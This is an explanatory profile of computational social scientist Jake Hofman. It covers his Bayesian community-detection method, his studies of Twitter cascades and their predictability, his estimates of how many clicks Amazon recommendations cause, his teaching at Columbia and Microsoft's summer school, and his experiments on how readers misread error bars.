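# The career and research of Jake M. Hofman

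## Who is Jake Hofman, and how did a physicist come to study social data?

Jake M. Hofman is a computational social scientist at Microsoft Research in New York City. He studies how people behave and how they interact with one another and with technology. He came to the subject from physics. His doctorate was on statistical methods for biological images and for networks. It produced a method for finding groups in a network that works as well on a football schedule or a university's email as on biological networks.

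Jake Hofman's Microsoft Research staff profile listed him as a Senior Principal Researcher in July 2026, and there is no sign that he has moved since. He is also an adjunct assistant professor at Columbia University, where he has taught for many years.

Computational social science is the study of human behaviour with large digital records, statistical models and online experiments. It asks how ideas and technology spread through cultures and how new forms of communication affect society, questions that Hofman (2019) takes from mid-century social science in his lecture slides, *Introduction and Overview*. Conventional methods rarely let researchers observe the relevant behaviour, but electronic records now do. Hofman's work also repeatedly involves randomised experiments and large language models (LLMs). A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance, so that a difference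 in outcome points to the condition as its cause. An LLM is an AI system trained on text that answers in ordinary language.

### From Columbia to Yahoo! to Microsoft

Hofman earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at Boston University and then a doctorate in physics at Columbia. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jacob Jake Hofman* gives the year as 2008, the thesis title as *Statistical Inference for Biophysical Image and Network Data*, and the adviser as Chris H. Wiggins, who was not in the physics department. Columbia University's *Chris H. Wiggins* describes him as an applied mathematician with a doctorate in theoretical physics who works on computational biology and has interests ranging from biopolymers to machine learning. A student of his could use the same tools to study cells and social networks.

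Hofman was at Yahoo! Research by 4 December 2008, according to the slides for his talk *Community detection* (Hofman, 2008). Accounts disagree about which group he belonged to there. Some later biographies, such as Math for America's *Jake Hofman*, describe him as a Research Scientist in "Microeconomics and Social Systems", while others say "Social Dynamics". The second name probably refers to the earlier period. His colleague Siddharth Suri writes that he himself joined the "Human & Social Dynamics group" under the sociologist Duncan Watts in August 2008, and Hofman's December slides thank Watts. Hofman most likely started in Watts's group and was in Microeconomics and Social Systems by the time he left. The date of the change is unclear.

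Hofman left Yahoo with most of his colleagues. In April 2012 Yahoo announced that it was cutting 2,000 employees, about 14 per cent of its workforce, including research staff. The following month Microsoft announced a New York laboratory that The New York Times, in *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*, called "essentially a transplanted team from Yahoo." Jennifer Chayes, the mathematical physicist who ran it alongside Microsoft's New England laboratory, wrote in *Start Spreading the News … Announcing Microsoft Research New York City!* that seeing how well the researchers worked together during talks had inspired Microsoft to expand on the East Coast. The two accounts are compatible, since the layoffs made a whole team available and Microsoft wanted all of it because its members worked well together.

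The laboratory opened on 3 May 2012 with fifteen researchers. In the company's announcement, *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, Knies names Hofman among the founding members as an expert in computational social science. In a post at the end of that first year, Chayes listed all fifteen by field: five in economics, three in machine learning, two in information retrieval, and five in computational and behavioural social science (Watts, Dan Goldstein, Sharad Goel, Suri and Hofman). Hofman continued to collaborate with Watts, notably on how far anyone can predict social behaviour.

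### The trouble with modularity

Hofman's main paper from his doctoral years, *Bayesian Approach to Network Modularity* (Hofman and Wiggins, 2008), published in *Physical Review Letters*, is about modules in networks. A module, or community, is a group of nodes that connect to one another in a different pattern than to the rest of the network, usually more densely. Physicists had mostly looked for modules by defining a score for each way of dividing a network and then searching for the division with the best score. Hofman and Wiggins complained that researchers had put much effort into how to optimise such scores and less into which score to optimise.

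The most familiar score is modularity, due to Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan:

$$\text{modularity}=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of link ends attached to its nodes. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share expected there if links were placed at random but every node kept its number of links.

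Choosing the division with the highest score can give the wrong answer even on a very simple network. Suppose a network has 30 groups of five nodes, with a link between every two nodes in a group, and the groups form a ring with a single link from each to the next. Each group has 10 internal links and the ring adds 30 more, so $L = 330$. Each group has 22 of the 660 link ends, or one thirtieth. The correct division therefore scores $300/330 - 30 \times (1/30)^2$, which is about 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs makes 15 of the ring links internal and raises the score to $315/330 - 15 \times (1/15)^2$, about 0.888. A better search algorithm would only find this wrong division more reliably.

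This is the "resolution limit". The penalty for merging two groups depends on their share of the whole network, so it shrinks as the network grows, until a single link between them outweighs it. With groups of five, merging them in pairs raises the score once the ring has more than 22 groups, and with groups of four the threshold is 14.

### A recipe for a network, run backwards

Hofman and Wiggins started with a recipe for generating a network with $K$ modules, a simple version of what statisticians call a stochastic block model. For each of the $N$ nodes, a roll of a $K$-sided die with bias $\pi$ determines the node's module $\sigma_i$. For each pair of nodes, a coin flip then determines whether they are linked. One coin, which gives a link with probability $\vartheta_c$, is used for pairs in the same module, and another, which gives a link with probability $\vartheta_d$, for pairs in different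 modules. The task is to infer the die rolls and the biases of the die and coins from the links alone.

The probability of a given set of links $A$ together with a given assignment of nodes is

$$p(A,\sigma\mid\pi,\vartheta,K)=\vartheta_c^{\,c_+}(1-\vartheta_c)^{c_-}\,\vartheta_d^{\,d_+}(1-\vartheta_d)^{d_-}\prod_{\mu=1}^{K}\pi_\mu^{\,n_\mu}$$

where $c_+$ and $c_-$ count the linked and unlinked pairs inside modules, $d_+$ and $d_-$ count the same for pairs that straddle two modules, and $n_\mu$ is the number of nodes in module $\mu$.

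The negative logarithm of this probability is the energy of a Potts model, a standard physics model of magnetism in which each site has a "spin" that can take one of $K$ values. Here, each node's spin is its module. When links are more common inside modules than between them, two nodes in the same module lower the energy if they are linked and raise it if they are not. Earlier physics methods minimised almost the same energy, but the user had to set the strengths of these two effects in advance, and Hofman and Wiggins trace the resolution limit to that choice. Their method estimates the strengths from the network instead.

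In the ring of 30 groups, every pair of nodes inside a module has a link under the correct division. If the groups are merged in pairs, 360 of the 675 pairs of nodes within modules have no link, which the formula penalizes heavily. With the die and the coins set to their best-fitting biases in each case, the natural logarithm of the probability is about −717 for the correct division and −986 for the merged one. The formula therefore overwhelmingly favors the correct division, whereas modularity favored the merged one.

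Best-fitting values cannot settle the number of modules in general, though, because a model with more modules always fits at least as well. Hofman and Wiggins instead used a quantity called the evidence, which averages over all possible settings:

$$p(A\mid K)=\sum_{\sigma}\int d\vartheta\int d\pi\;p(A,\sigma\mid\pi,\vartheta,K)\,p(\vartheta)\,p(\pi)$$

The factors $p(\vartheta)$ and $p(\pi)$ are prior distributions, which describe how plausible each bias was before anyone looked at the network. A model with more modules than it needs spreads its probability over many networks that did not occur, leaving less for the one that did. The evidence is therefore higher for models that fit the network well and lower for models that are needlessly complex. The paper credits this statistical idea to work by Harold Jeffreys in 1935.

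The obstacle is the sum over assignments, which has $K^N$ terms. For 115 nodes and 12 modules that is roughly $10^{124}$. So Hofman and Wiggins turned to a variational approximation, a technique that physicists had long used and machine-learning researchers had recently adopted. They replaced the true distribution over everything unknown with a simpler one, $q$, in which each node's module, the die and the coins are all independent of one another. They then adjusted $q$ to make the following "free energy" as small as possible:

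$$F\{q;A\}=-\sum_{\sigma}\int d\vartheta\int d\pi\;q(\sigma,\pi,\vartheta)\,\ln\frac{p(A,\sigma,\pi,\vartheta\mid K)}{q(\sigma,\pi,\vartheta)}\;\geq\;-\ln p(A\mid K)$$

$F$ cannot fall below the negative logarithm of the evidence, and the gap between them measures how far $q$ is from the true distribution. Lowering $F$ therefore improves both the estimate of the evidence and the estimate of who belongs to which group.

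The minimisation runs in a loop. It starts from a random guess at $Q_{i\mu}$, the probability that node $i$ is in module $\mu$, and computes the expected strengths of the two effects, $\langle J_L\rangle$ and $\langle J_G\rangle$, along with a cost $\langle h_\mu\rangle$ that is higher for smaller modules. It then revises every node:

$$Q_{i\mu}\propto\exp\Big\{\sum_{j\neq i}\big[\langle J_L\rangle A_{ij}-\langle J_G\rangle\big]Q_{j\mu}-\langle h_\mu\rangle\Big\}$$

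A node moves towards modules that contain its neighbours and away from modules full of nodes it has no link to. The new assignments change the expected counts of links inside and between modules, and those counts update the estimates of the coins and the die. The loop repeats until $F$ stops falling. It always reaches a local minimum, but this may not be the lowest one, so the user should run it from several random starts.

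Choosing the number of modules then takes almost no extra work. The user supplies only a maximum. As the loop runs, the probability that any node occupies a surplus module goes to zero, and the number of modules that still have members is the answer. This method uses a bound on the evidence rather than the evidence itself, and the two are not guaranteed to agree. *A Bayesian framework for community detection in networks*, a 2007 workshop abstract by Hofman and Wiggins, reports a reassuring but limited test on one network small enough for an exact calculation. Starting from four possible modules, the loop emptied one, and the approximate evidence peaked at the true number, three.

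### How well it worked

To test the resolution limit, Hofman and Wiggins used a ring much like the one above, with 10 to 20 groups of four nodes each. The preprint, *A Bayesian Approach to Network Modularity* (Hofman and Wiggins, 2007), gives the full results. Their method found the right number of groups every time. Modularity was right up to 14 groups, then failed at the point expected from the arithmetic, giving 8 groups when there were 15 and 11 when there were 20. Their method was also fast, taking about six minutes on a laptop of the day to analyze a network of a million nodes with four modules. They released the code as free software called vbmod (*variational bayesian inference for network modularity*).

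A ring of identical groups suits a model that assumes one link density for all modules. The paper's real network, the 2000 schedule of American college football, is a harder test. It has 115 teams as nodes and 613 games as links. Teams play mostly within their conference, so the conferences serve as the known correct modules. Without being told the number of modules, the method found 12, matching the 12 conferences, and put 105 of the 115 teams in the correct one. Most of the ten errors were independent teams, which the data label as a group although they do not favour one another as opponents. A model with a single link probability for all within-module pairs cannot describe such a group well. By his December 2008 talk, Hofman had moved on to a fuller version with a separate link probability for each pairing of modules, and he used the evidence to decide when a network justified the extra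 parameters.

Hofman and his colleagues also applied the same statistics to biology. To watch a single molecule change shape, biophysicists attach two dyes to it and record how much energy passes from one to the other, which depends steeply on the distance between them. This produces a noisy trace that hops between levels, and the experimenter has to work out how many levels there really are. The problem is like choosing the number of modules, but for a time series. In *Graphical models for inferring single molecule dynamics*, Bronson, Hofman and colleagues (2010) explain how a program called vbFRET estimates the number of levels, again by maximising an approximate evidence. Hofman's address on the paper was by then Yahoo! Research. The program has lasted, but according to the 2023 review *Recent Advances in Single-Molecule Tracking and Imaging Techniques*, its main shortcoming was that it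 could not combine traces whose parameters differ.

At Yahoo!, Hofman applied the network method to people. In the 2008 talk, he used it on co-authors at a physics conference and on a university's email, where two people were linked if each had written to the other. Some modules made immediate sense, such as one of female graduate students in the same major, across all years. Another contained third- and fourth-year undergraduates from various majors, with no obvious connection. The football data had included each team's conference, which could be used to check the modules, but the email data had only partial labels, such as age, gender and department. Hofman reported "some correlation" between the modules and these attributes, but called the match "unclear without additional information".

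## How far did he find that social behaviour can be predicted?

Hofman's forecasts of social behaviour were usually good on average but poor for individual cases. On Twitter, which he studied most closely, his best model accounted for a little under half of the variation in how far posts spread. He and his colleagues attributed much of the rest to chance.

Hofman's work on modules was hard to check because nobody knew the correct grouping of a real email network. Forecasts are easier to check because they can be compared with what happens. Duncan Watts, the sociologist he had worked with since Yahoo!, co-wrote all four main studies and both essays that drew lessons from them. Watts had long been interested in luck, and in 2006 he published an experiment with Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds on how unpredictable success is in an artificial cultural market. Amit Sharma, a computer scientist,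 led the study of recommendation systems while at Cornell. He then joined Microsoft Research, where he worked on the later Twitter study and the first essay.

### Web searches against simpler forecasts

In 2009 many people were excited about search engines as a source of data on the offline world. The volume of searches for terms such as "flu" had a correlation of about 0.95 with the number of flu cases. Hofman's Yahoo! colleague Sharad Goel was less impressed. In *What Can Search Predict?*, Goel (2009) pointed out that one can forecast cloud in Cold Bay, Alaska, with 97 per cent accuracy by saying "cloudy" every day, because the town has only ten sunny days a year.

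Goel, Hofman, Watts and two others therefore compared forecasts based on search volume with simpler baseline models fitted to other public data. They predicted the opening-weekend revenue of films, the first-month sales of video games and the positions of songs on the Billboard Hot 100, typically days to weeks ahead. Search volume had predictive value in every case, but the baselines often beat it. According to Goel, adding search to a baseline generally improved it modestly. The team's paper, *Predicting consumer behavior with Web search* (2010), describes the gain as anywhere from modest to dramatic, depending on the application. For flu, the team found that search added only modestly to an autoregressive model, which forecasts a quantity from its own recent values.

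Search data are still cheap, quick to obtain and available for almost any subject, so they are useful when there is no good baseline or when small gains in accuracy are worth money. But a high correlation alone does not show that search data add anything new.

### Who sets off a large cascade?

Marketers would like to find "influencers", people who can start a long chain of sharing. But people usually identify influencers after something has succeeded, and forget the similar people whose posts did not spread. Twitter made it possible to count the failures too. In *Everyone's an Influencer* (2011), Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues followed 74 million postings of shortened web links by 1.6 million users over two months in late 2009.

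They also collected the network of who followed whom. If one user posted a link and a follower posted it later, they credited the first user with influencing the second, and so on down the chain. The resulting tree of users is called a cascade. A follower may have seen the link from several people, so they tried crediting the earliest, the latest, or all of them equally, with much the same results. The median cascade had a size of one, meaning that nobody reposted the link, and the average size was 1.14.

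The researchers then tried to predict each user's influence in the second month from data available at the end of the first. They defined influence as the logarithm of the average size of a user's cascades. They used a regression tree, which splits users into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average for each group. The available data included followers, accounts followed, number of tweets, joining date and past influence, but the tree used only the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before. Its highest prediction, about 8.7 reposts per link, was for users who had more than about 1,870 followers and had received at least 6.2 reposts per link from them.

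To judge such a model, Hofman and his colleagues mostly used a measure called $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i-\bar{s})^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the actual outcome for case $i$, $\hat{s}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{s}$ is the average outcome. A model that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. When Bakshy and colleagues compared each group's predicted influence with its actual average, $R^2$ was 0.98. When they compared predictions with individual users, it was 0.34. Both figures are correct. Users with many followers and a good record do have more influence on average, but most of them still do not start large cascades. (Hofman later ran experiments on how readily readers confuse these two kinds of accuracy.)

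The model used no information about the content of the posts, so the researchers tested whether adding it would improve the predictions. They took 1,000 links, deliberately including the 100 with the largest cascades, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate them. After discarding spam, dead links and pages in other languages, they had 795. Links that raters found more interesting, or that gave them more positive feelings, spread further on average. But adding the ratings and the type of content did not improve the predictions, and $R^2$ was 0.31. This figure is not quite comparable with the earlier 0.34, because the sample was far smaller and the model now had to predict the spread of single posts, which varies more than a user's average.

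Bakshy and colleagues advised marketers to target many people at once and rely on the averages. The best people to target depend on the costs. Suppose that each user charges one cent per follower for a sponsored post. If recruiting users were otherwise free, the least influential, with about 14 followers each, would give more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. Even if recruiting each user cost another $100, fairly ordinary users would be the best value. The most influential users became the best value only when that recruiting cost reached about $1,000.

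These calculations assume that a paid post spreads like an unpaid one, but the study included no paid posts. The measure of influence is also imperfect. Two people with similar interests may independently post the same link, which the method counts as influence, and it misses people who read a link but do not repost it. Hofman and his coauthors asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses to test in experiments.

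### Clicks that would have happened anyway

A model can forecast well without showing what would happen if somebody changed the system. Online shops face this problem with recommendations. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) analysed data in which about 30 per cent of visits to Amazon product pages came through recommendations. But someone who is looking at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for a hat anyway.

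Switching recommendations off for a random set of customers would be the cleanest test, but it is costly for the shop, so the researchers looked for natural experiments instead. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million users of Microsoft's Bing Toolbar who had agreed to share them. The records covered 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million products. A code in each Amazon web address showed whether the visitor had come from a recommendation or directly, for example from a search.

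They split the clicks from one product to a recommended one into two parts:

$$r=\rho\,(v-v')+\sigma v'$$

In this equation, $r$ is the number of clicks on the recommendation and $v$ is the number of visits to the first product's page. Of those visits, $v'$ are by people who might have looked for the recommended product anyway, and $\sigma$ is the share of them who go on to it. The first term counts the clicks that the recommendation causes, at rate $\rho$. The second counts "convenience" clicks, but nobody can observe $v'$.

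Now suppose that the gloves appear on television and their page suddenly gets 1,000 extra visitors. If the publicity had also made people want hats, direct visits to the hat page should rise as well. If they stay flat, demand for the hat has probably not changed, so $v'$ has not changed either and the convenience clicks cancel out when one compares the two days. The causal rate is then simply the change in clicks divided by the change in visits:

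$$\rho=\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta v}$$

If the 1,000 extra visitors produce 30 extra clicks on the hat, the rate is 3 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues required a surge to be at least five times the product's median daily traffic, five times the previous day's and five times the previous week's average. They found 4,774 such surges and kept the 4,314 in which direct visits to a recommended product varied by no more than 30 per cent of the size of the surge. The 30 per cent limit is fairly loose, but any shared demand it missed would add convenience clicks and make recommendations look more effective than they are.

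The estimated causal rate was about 3 per cent. Applied to normal traffic in the week before each surge, it accounted for only about a quarter of the clicks that people had made on recommendations. Hofman and his co-authors concluded that at least 75 per cent of those clicks would probably have happened anyway.

The "at least" depends on surge visitors responding to recommendations much as other visitors do. If they had come for a bargain, for example, they might have ignored everything else on the page. The researchers checked the price histories of 30 products and found no noticeable price change on the day of the surge, and leaving out the holiday season did not significantly change the results. But surges were more common for popular products and e-books, and their visitors included more people with a strong interest in the product's category. The estimate also covers only the "Customers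 who bought this also bought" list.

The best outside check is a randomised experiment cited in the paper, in which recommendations raised page views by 5 to 9 per cent among 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site. If a quarter of Amazon's recommendation traffic is causal, recommendations account for roughly 8 per cent of all its product traffic. This agreement is encouraging, though it could be partly luck because the sites differ. Sharma, Hofman and Watts later generalised the approach into the "split-door" method, which searches for any period when direct traffic to the recommended product is statistically independent of traffic to the first product, and so does not require a surge.

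### A poor model or bad luck?

The 2011 Twitter study left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Better data might have explained more of it, or the outcomes might have been largely random. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues tried to distinguish between these possibilities.

They began with an idealised world in which success depends on "skill", meaning every stable attribute of a person or product that affects the outcome, and on luck. If a forecaster knew each item's skill $Q$ perfectly, the share of the variance in success $S$ that remained would be

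$$F=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid Q)]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}=1-R^2$$

$F$ ranges from 0, when outcomes depend only on skill and perfect prediction is possible, to 1, when they depend only on luck and the best forecaster can only predict the average for everyone. Real models predict less well than the best forecaster could because they measure skill badly, so an $R^2$ below 1 can reflect both luck and poor measurement.

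The researchers gathered 852 million tweets from February 2015 with links to 100 popular English-language sites. They fitted models to the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. Their most accurate method was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Given only information about the content, including how well the same link had done before, it had an $R^2$ below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised $R^2$ to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the user's past posts raised it to 0.42 for all tweets and to 0.48 for the 183 million with complete information. Further features barely helped, and the user's past success alone predicted almost as well as all the features together.

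Martin and colleagues described 0.48 as a clear advance on the 0.34 from 2011. An improvement is plausible, but the two figures came from different tasks. The earlier one was for predicting a user's average influence, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the later one was for predicting the size of each cascade.

They also argued that if one crude feature does nearly as well as a long list, much of what remains is probably chance. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because all the features might miss the same thing. So they built a simulated world in which they could know everything. It was a network of seven million users, with followers distributed roughly as on Twitter, through which posts spread like an infection. Earlier work by Goel, Ashton Anderson, Hofman and Watts had shown that such a model can reproduce the sizes of real cascades. (The same work introduced "structural virality",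 the average distance between two members of a cascade, which is low for a single broadcast and high for a long chain of sharing.)

The simulation ran 1,000 cascades for each combination of 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, eight billion in all. Each set of 1,000 had identical starting conditions, so any differences in size within it were due to chance. When all posts were equally infectious, at a level that matched Twitter's average cascade, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an $R^2$ of 0.93. Letting infectiousness vary by just 15 per cent around an average of 0.2 new people per person cut the limit to 0.60, even when the forecaster knew the exact value for every post, probably because more infectious posts produce larger cascades that also vary more. Errors in the forecaster's knowledge also lowered the limit. In one setting, $R^2$ fell from 0.8 to below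 0.6 as the typical error in estimating infectiousness rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

The simulation shows that a large share of the variation can be irreducible under realistic-looking assumptions. It does not determine the limit for the real Twitter, where people cluster by interest and have limited attention, and Hofman and his co-authors expected richer models to give somewhat different numbers. $R^2$ is also sensitive to a few enormous cascades. Still, few social settings offer nearly as much data as Twitter, so forecasts made in advance seem unlikely to do much better elsewhere.

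### How the question changes the answer

Other researchers had reported much better results on what looked like the same problem. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, an essay in *Science*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) argued that many of these disagreements come from choices about what to predict and how to score it. They applied one simple model, based on a user's past success, to the 2015 tweets and varied only those choices. The model left 60 per cent of the variance unexplained when scored by $R^2$ on the full data, but a researcher using a different measure on a subset of the data could call it "extremely accurate".

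The other measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A model can get the order mostly right and still predict the sizes badly. Plain accuracy can overstate a model's skill even more. Fewer than 3 per cent of the cascades in the data reached ten retweeters, so always predicting that a post will fall short of ten would be right more than 97 per cent of the time.

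The timing of the forecast also matters. In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) argued that estimating a cascade's final size from its first few shares is a "pathological" task, because almost all cascades stay small. They instead asked whether a cascade that had already reached a given size would double. About half do, whatever size they have reached. Hofman and colleagues called this approach "peeking". They accepted it as a way to detect popular content early, but objected to describing it in the same terms as a forecast made before anyone has shared the post. For example, a film's opening weekend helps predict its total takings, but those figures come too late to help a studio decide what film to make.

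The distinction is useful, though Hofman's own best predictor doesn't fit it neatly. A user's past success is known in advance, but it doesn't help someone decide what to write any more than a film's opening-weekend revenue does.

The essay recommended that researchers agree on shared tasks, data and measures, as entrants did for the Netflix prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Researchers who cannot do this should report several measures and disclose all the choices they tried. For stronger claims, they should pre-register the work by writing down their analysis plan before they see the data. They should also try to estimate the best achievable score. If a model is close to that score, researchers might do better to work on interventions that do not need accurate forecasts.

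Many social scientists object that chasing predictive accuracy produces complicated models that nobody can interpret and that fail on new data. Hofman and colleagues conceded that this objection has some merit, but replied that simple models do not necessarily generalise better, and that researchers can often find a simpler version of an accurate model afterwards without losing much accuracy. They also distinguished feeling that one understands something from being able to predict it, since people can have either without the other. The Twitter results support the point about simpler versions, as a single feature predicted nearly as well as the full model. But they also show the limits of simplifying a model, because knowing that successful users tend to stay successful does little to explain why they succeed.

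### Four kinds of research

Hofman, Watts and ten co-authors turned the argument into a classification in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (*Nature*, 2021). They sorted research by whether it tries to estimate causes and effects, and by how seriously it tests predictions of outcomes. This gives four kinds of research, and Hofman's own studies include examples of three.

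| Kind of research | Estimates causes? | Tests predictions? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | No | No | Measuring how many links on Twitter nobody reposts |
| Explanatory | Yes | No | Estimating how many visits Amazon's recommendations cause |
| Predictive | No | Yes | Forecasting the size of a cascade from the user's record |
| Integrative | Yes | Yes | Forecasting how far links will spread if a marketer pays ordinary users to post them, then running the campaign |

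Integrative research is rare, and Hofman and his colleagues wanted more of it. It is harder than ordinary prediction because the forecast has to hold after someone changes the situation. A model trained on what users chose to post could fail once money was involved, even if it had worked perfectly until then. According to Watts's Computational Social Science Lab, the article suggests testing models in settings other than the one they were developed in, and alternating between predictive and explanatory work. It also recommends that researchers label each contribution as one of the four kinds, pre-register predictive analyses, and set common tasks for explanatory models so that rival causal explanations can be tested in the same way.

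## How does he teach data science, and what has he found about how people read evidence?

Hofman teaches students to start with a good question, collect messy data themselves and check the answer. His summer school now ends with an attempt to reproduce a published study. In experiments on readers, he found that a standard kind of scientific chart makes treatments look much more effective than they are, even to experts. He also found that showing people how a simple model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes.

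### Modeling Social Data

In early 2013 Hofman taught a class on computational social science in Columbia's applied mathematics department with his former Yahoo! colleague Sharad Goel and the computer scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii. In *Class on computational social science this semester* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman urged his blog readers to take it. Hofman later taught a course at Columbia called Modeling Social Data.

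In the first lecture of the 2019 course, Hofman told students that they would need to know how to get data on what people do online, which questions researchers usually ask of it, how to make those questions precise, and how to interpret and communicate the results. The topics began with exploratory data analysis, which he described as "counting and plotting things", and went on to classification, regression and networks. *Networks* (Hofman, 2017), a lecture from an earlier year, starts with the history of the idea, from Jacob Moreno's drawings of relationships in 1933 to Mark Granovetter's work on weak ties in 1973. Nearly all the code in the course's public repository, *Modeling Social Data* at Columbia University (2017), is in Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, results and commentary so that a reader can rerun an analysis step by step.

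Hofman used his own papers as worked examples. One was a 2012 study with Goel and Irmak Sirer of how different groups of Americans use the web. It drew on a 100-gigabyte file with a year of browsing by 265,000 people, whom the ratings company Nielsen had paid to take part. The researchers first had to decide what to count, so they shortened each address to make all the pages of a service like Yahoo's email count as one site, and kept the 100,000 most popular of more than nine million sites.

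The researchers then found that women viewed 40 per cent more pages than men on average, and that people with postgraduate degrees used health sites about three times as much as people who had not finished high school. In a regression that accounted for other characteristics, differences by race and sex in the use of news, health and reference sites largely disappeared, while the effect of education remained large, though women still spent considerably more time on health sites on average. Hofman followed that average with a plot of how individual women and men varied, and warned that "means can be misleading". The researchers also tried to predict a person's sex, age group, race, education and income from the sites they visited. They fitted the models on 80 per cent of the users, tuned them on another 10 per cent and tested them on the rest, where accuracy was roughly 70 to 85 per cent.

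He also taught his paper on search forecasts, adding that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches, had since overestimated them in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Hofman ended the lecture with four rules: ask good questions, think before you code, keep the answers simple, and replicate. On the second, he told students that "5 minutes at the whiteboard is worth an hour at the keyboard".

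### The summer school

Hofman also directs Microsoft's Data Science Summer School, a free course for undergraduates at colleges in the New York area. It began in 2014, according to Kaiser's *Summer school data science research could trigger real world changes*. Microsoft Research credits Goel and the economist Justin Rao as its co-founders. Its main purpose is to bring a wider range of people into graduate study in computer science, so it has no course prerequisites, and Microsoft Research pays each student $3,000 and lets them keep the laptop they work on.

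The school originally lasted eight weeks, half for coursework and half for an original research project. It received more than 200 applications a year for eight places, according to Microsoft Research's *Data Science Summer School students take a fresh look* (2018). In 2020 the pandemic forced it online and cut it to four weeks, with one week each for background, the core curriculum, longer assignments and a replication project (Microsoft Research, 2020). Recent editions have been in person but still last four weeks. The thirteenth, which Hofman announced in an email shared in Chen's *Microsoft Research Data Science Summer School 2026* (2026), ran from 26 May to 19 June with 12 students. With eight students a year until 2020 and twelve since, about 128 people have attended.

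Early projects mostly used data about New York. In 2014 students analysed the police department's stop-and-frisk records and found that officers made more stops of young black men in an average year than there were young black men in the city. In 2018 students used the subway's countdown clocks to study waiting times. The F and 7 trains had the same typical wait, but waits for the F were much less predictable, so a passenger with a choice would do better on the 7. Allowing for bad days could add as much as 50 per cent to the time needed for a commute from the outer boroughs.

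Since 2019 the students have instead tried to reproduce a published analysis and then extend it. The first was a well-known paper on racial bias in police use of force. Microsoft Research reports that the replication took several weeks, mainly because of how the original data had been cleaned and coded, even though the paper had public data, simple methods and more than 100 pages of text and appendices. The 2020 class reproduced a widely read paper by Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian on using searches to estimate current economic activity. When the students extended it to later years, they found that a simple baseline without search data was now more accurate on average, which fits what Hofman and Goel had argued a decade earlier.

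The 2023 class had the most direct effect on published research. Using the authors' data from a study of air pollution during the COVID-19 lockdowns, the students found two potential errors. The authors published a correction, which changed the size of the effects but not the overall conclusions. Most of the other replications largely succeeded, including the 2025 one, on Twitter's crowd-sourced fact-checking system. These results are weak evidence of how reliable published work is in general, because the instructors choose papers with accessible data and methods that undergraduates can follow.

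Hofman told Kaiser that the aim was to teach students "what questions to ask and how to answer them", because software had made the mechanics easier. Math for America, a New York organisation that supports mathematics and science teachers, attributes his teaching to "a lifelong love of teaching and learning" in its profile of him.

### Putting large numbers in perspective

Dan Goldstein, another instructor at the summer school, has worked with Hofman since their time at Yahoo! and co-authored the papers on all the experiments below. Goldstein works across behavioural economics and computer science, was a marketing professor at London Business School, and has been president of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. Much of Hofman's earlier work used records of people's past behaviour, but with Goldstein he more often ran randomised experiments on how people understand what they read.

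Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) began by studying how people understand numbers in the news. A reader who learns that Americans own 300 million guns may have little idea whether that is a lot, but can easily picture about one gun per person. The researchers called such comparisons "perspectives" and paid online workers to write them for figures from real articles. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 participants, people who read the perspectives were better at remembering the figures, estimating ones they had not seen, and noticing when the researchers had altered one.

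### Why a precise average can mislead

Hofman and Goldstein then studied the charts that scientists use to report experiments. These usually show each group's average as a dot with an "error bar" extending above and below it. The bar can represent how precisely the researchers know the average, or how much individuals vary around it. A larger sample shrinks the first kind of bar but not the second.

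For example, suppose that a boulder pushed across ice slides either 90 or 110 metres, with equal chances. The true average is 100 metres, and every slide misses it by 10, so the standard deviation, which measures the spread between individual slides, is 10 metres. Now suppose that someone estimates the average from two slides. Half the time one is long and the other short, the errors cancel, and the estimate is exactly 100. Otherwise it is 90 or 110. The typical error, calculated in the same way as the standard deviation, is now about 7.1 metres. With four slides it is 5 metres, and with 100 it is 1 metre. This typical error of an average is called the standard error:

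$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of slides. After 100 slides the average is known well, but the next slide will still be 90 or 110 metres.

Hofman, Goldstein and Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who studies how people read charts, built a game on this idea in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020). Participants imagined sliding a boulder against an equally skilled opponent for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one. Both had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57 per cent of the time. The researchers chose an effect of this size because it is typical in psychology, neuroscience and medicine. The special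 boulder raises the chance of winning by seven percentage points, so it is worth 7 per cent of the prize, or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to someone who cares only about average winnings.

Everyone saw a chart based on the same 1,000 slides of each boulder. Some people's charts had error bars showing 95 per cent confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, or about one metre, and the two bars were far apart. Other people's showed 95 per cent prediction intervals, which extend 1.96 standard deviations either side, or about 30 metres, and the two bars overlapped almost completely.

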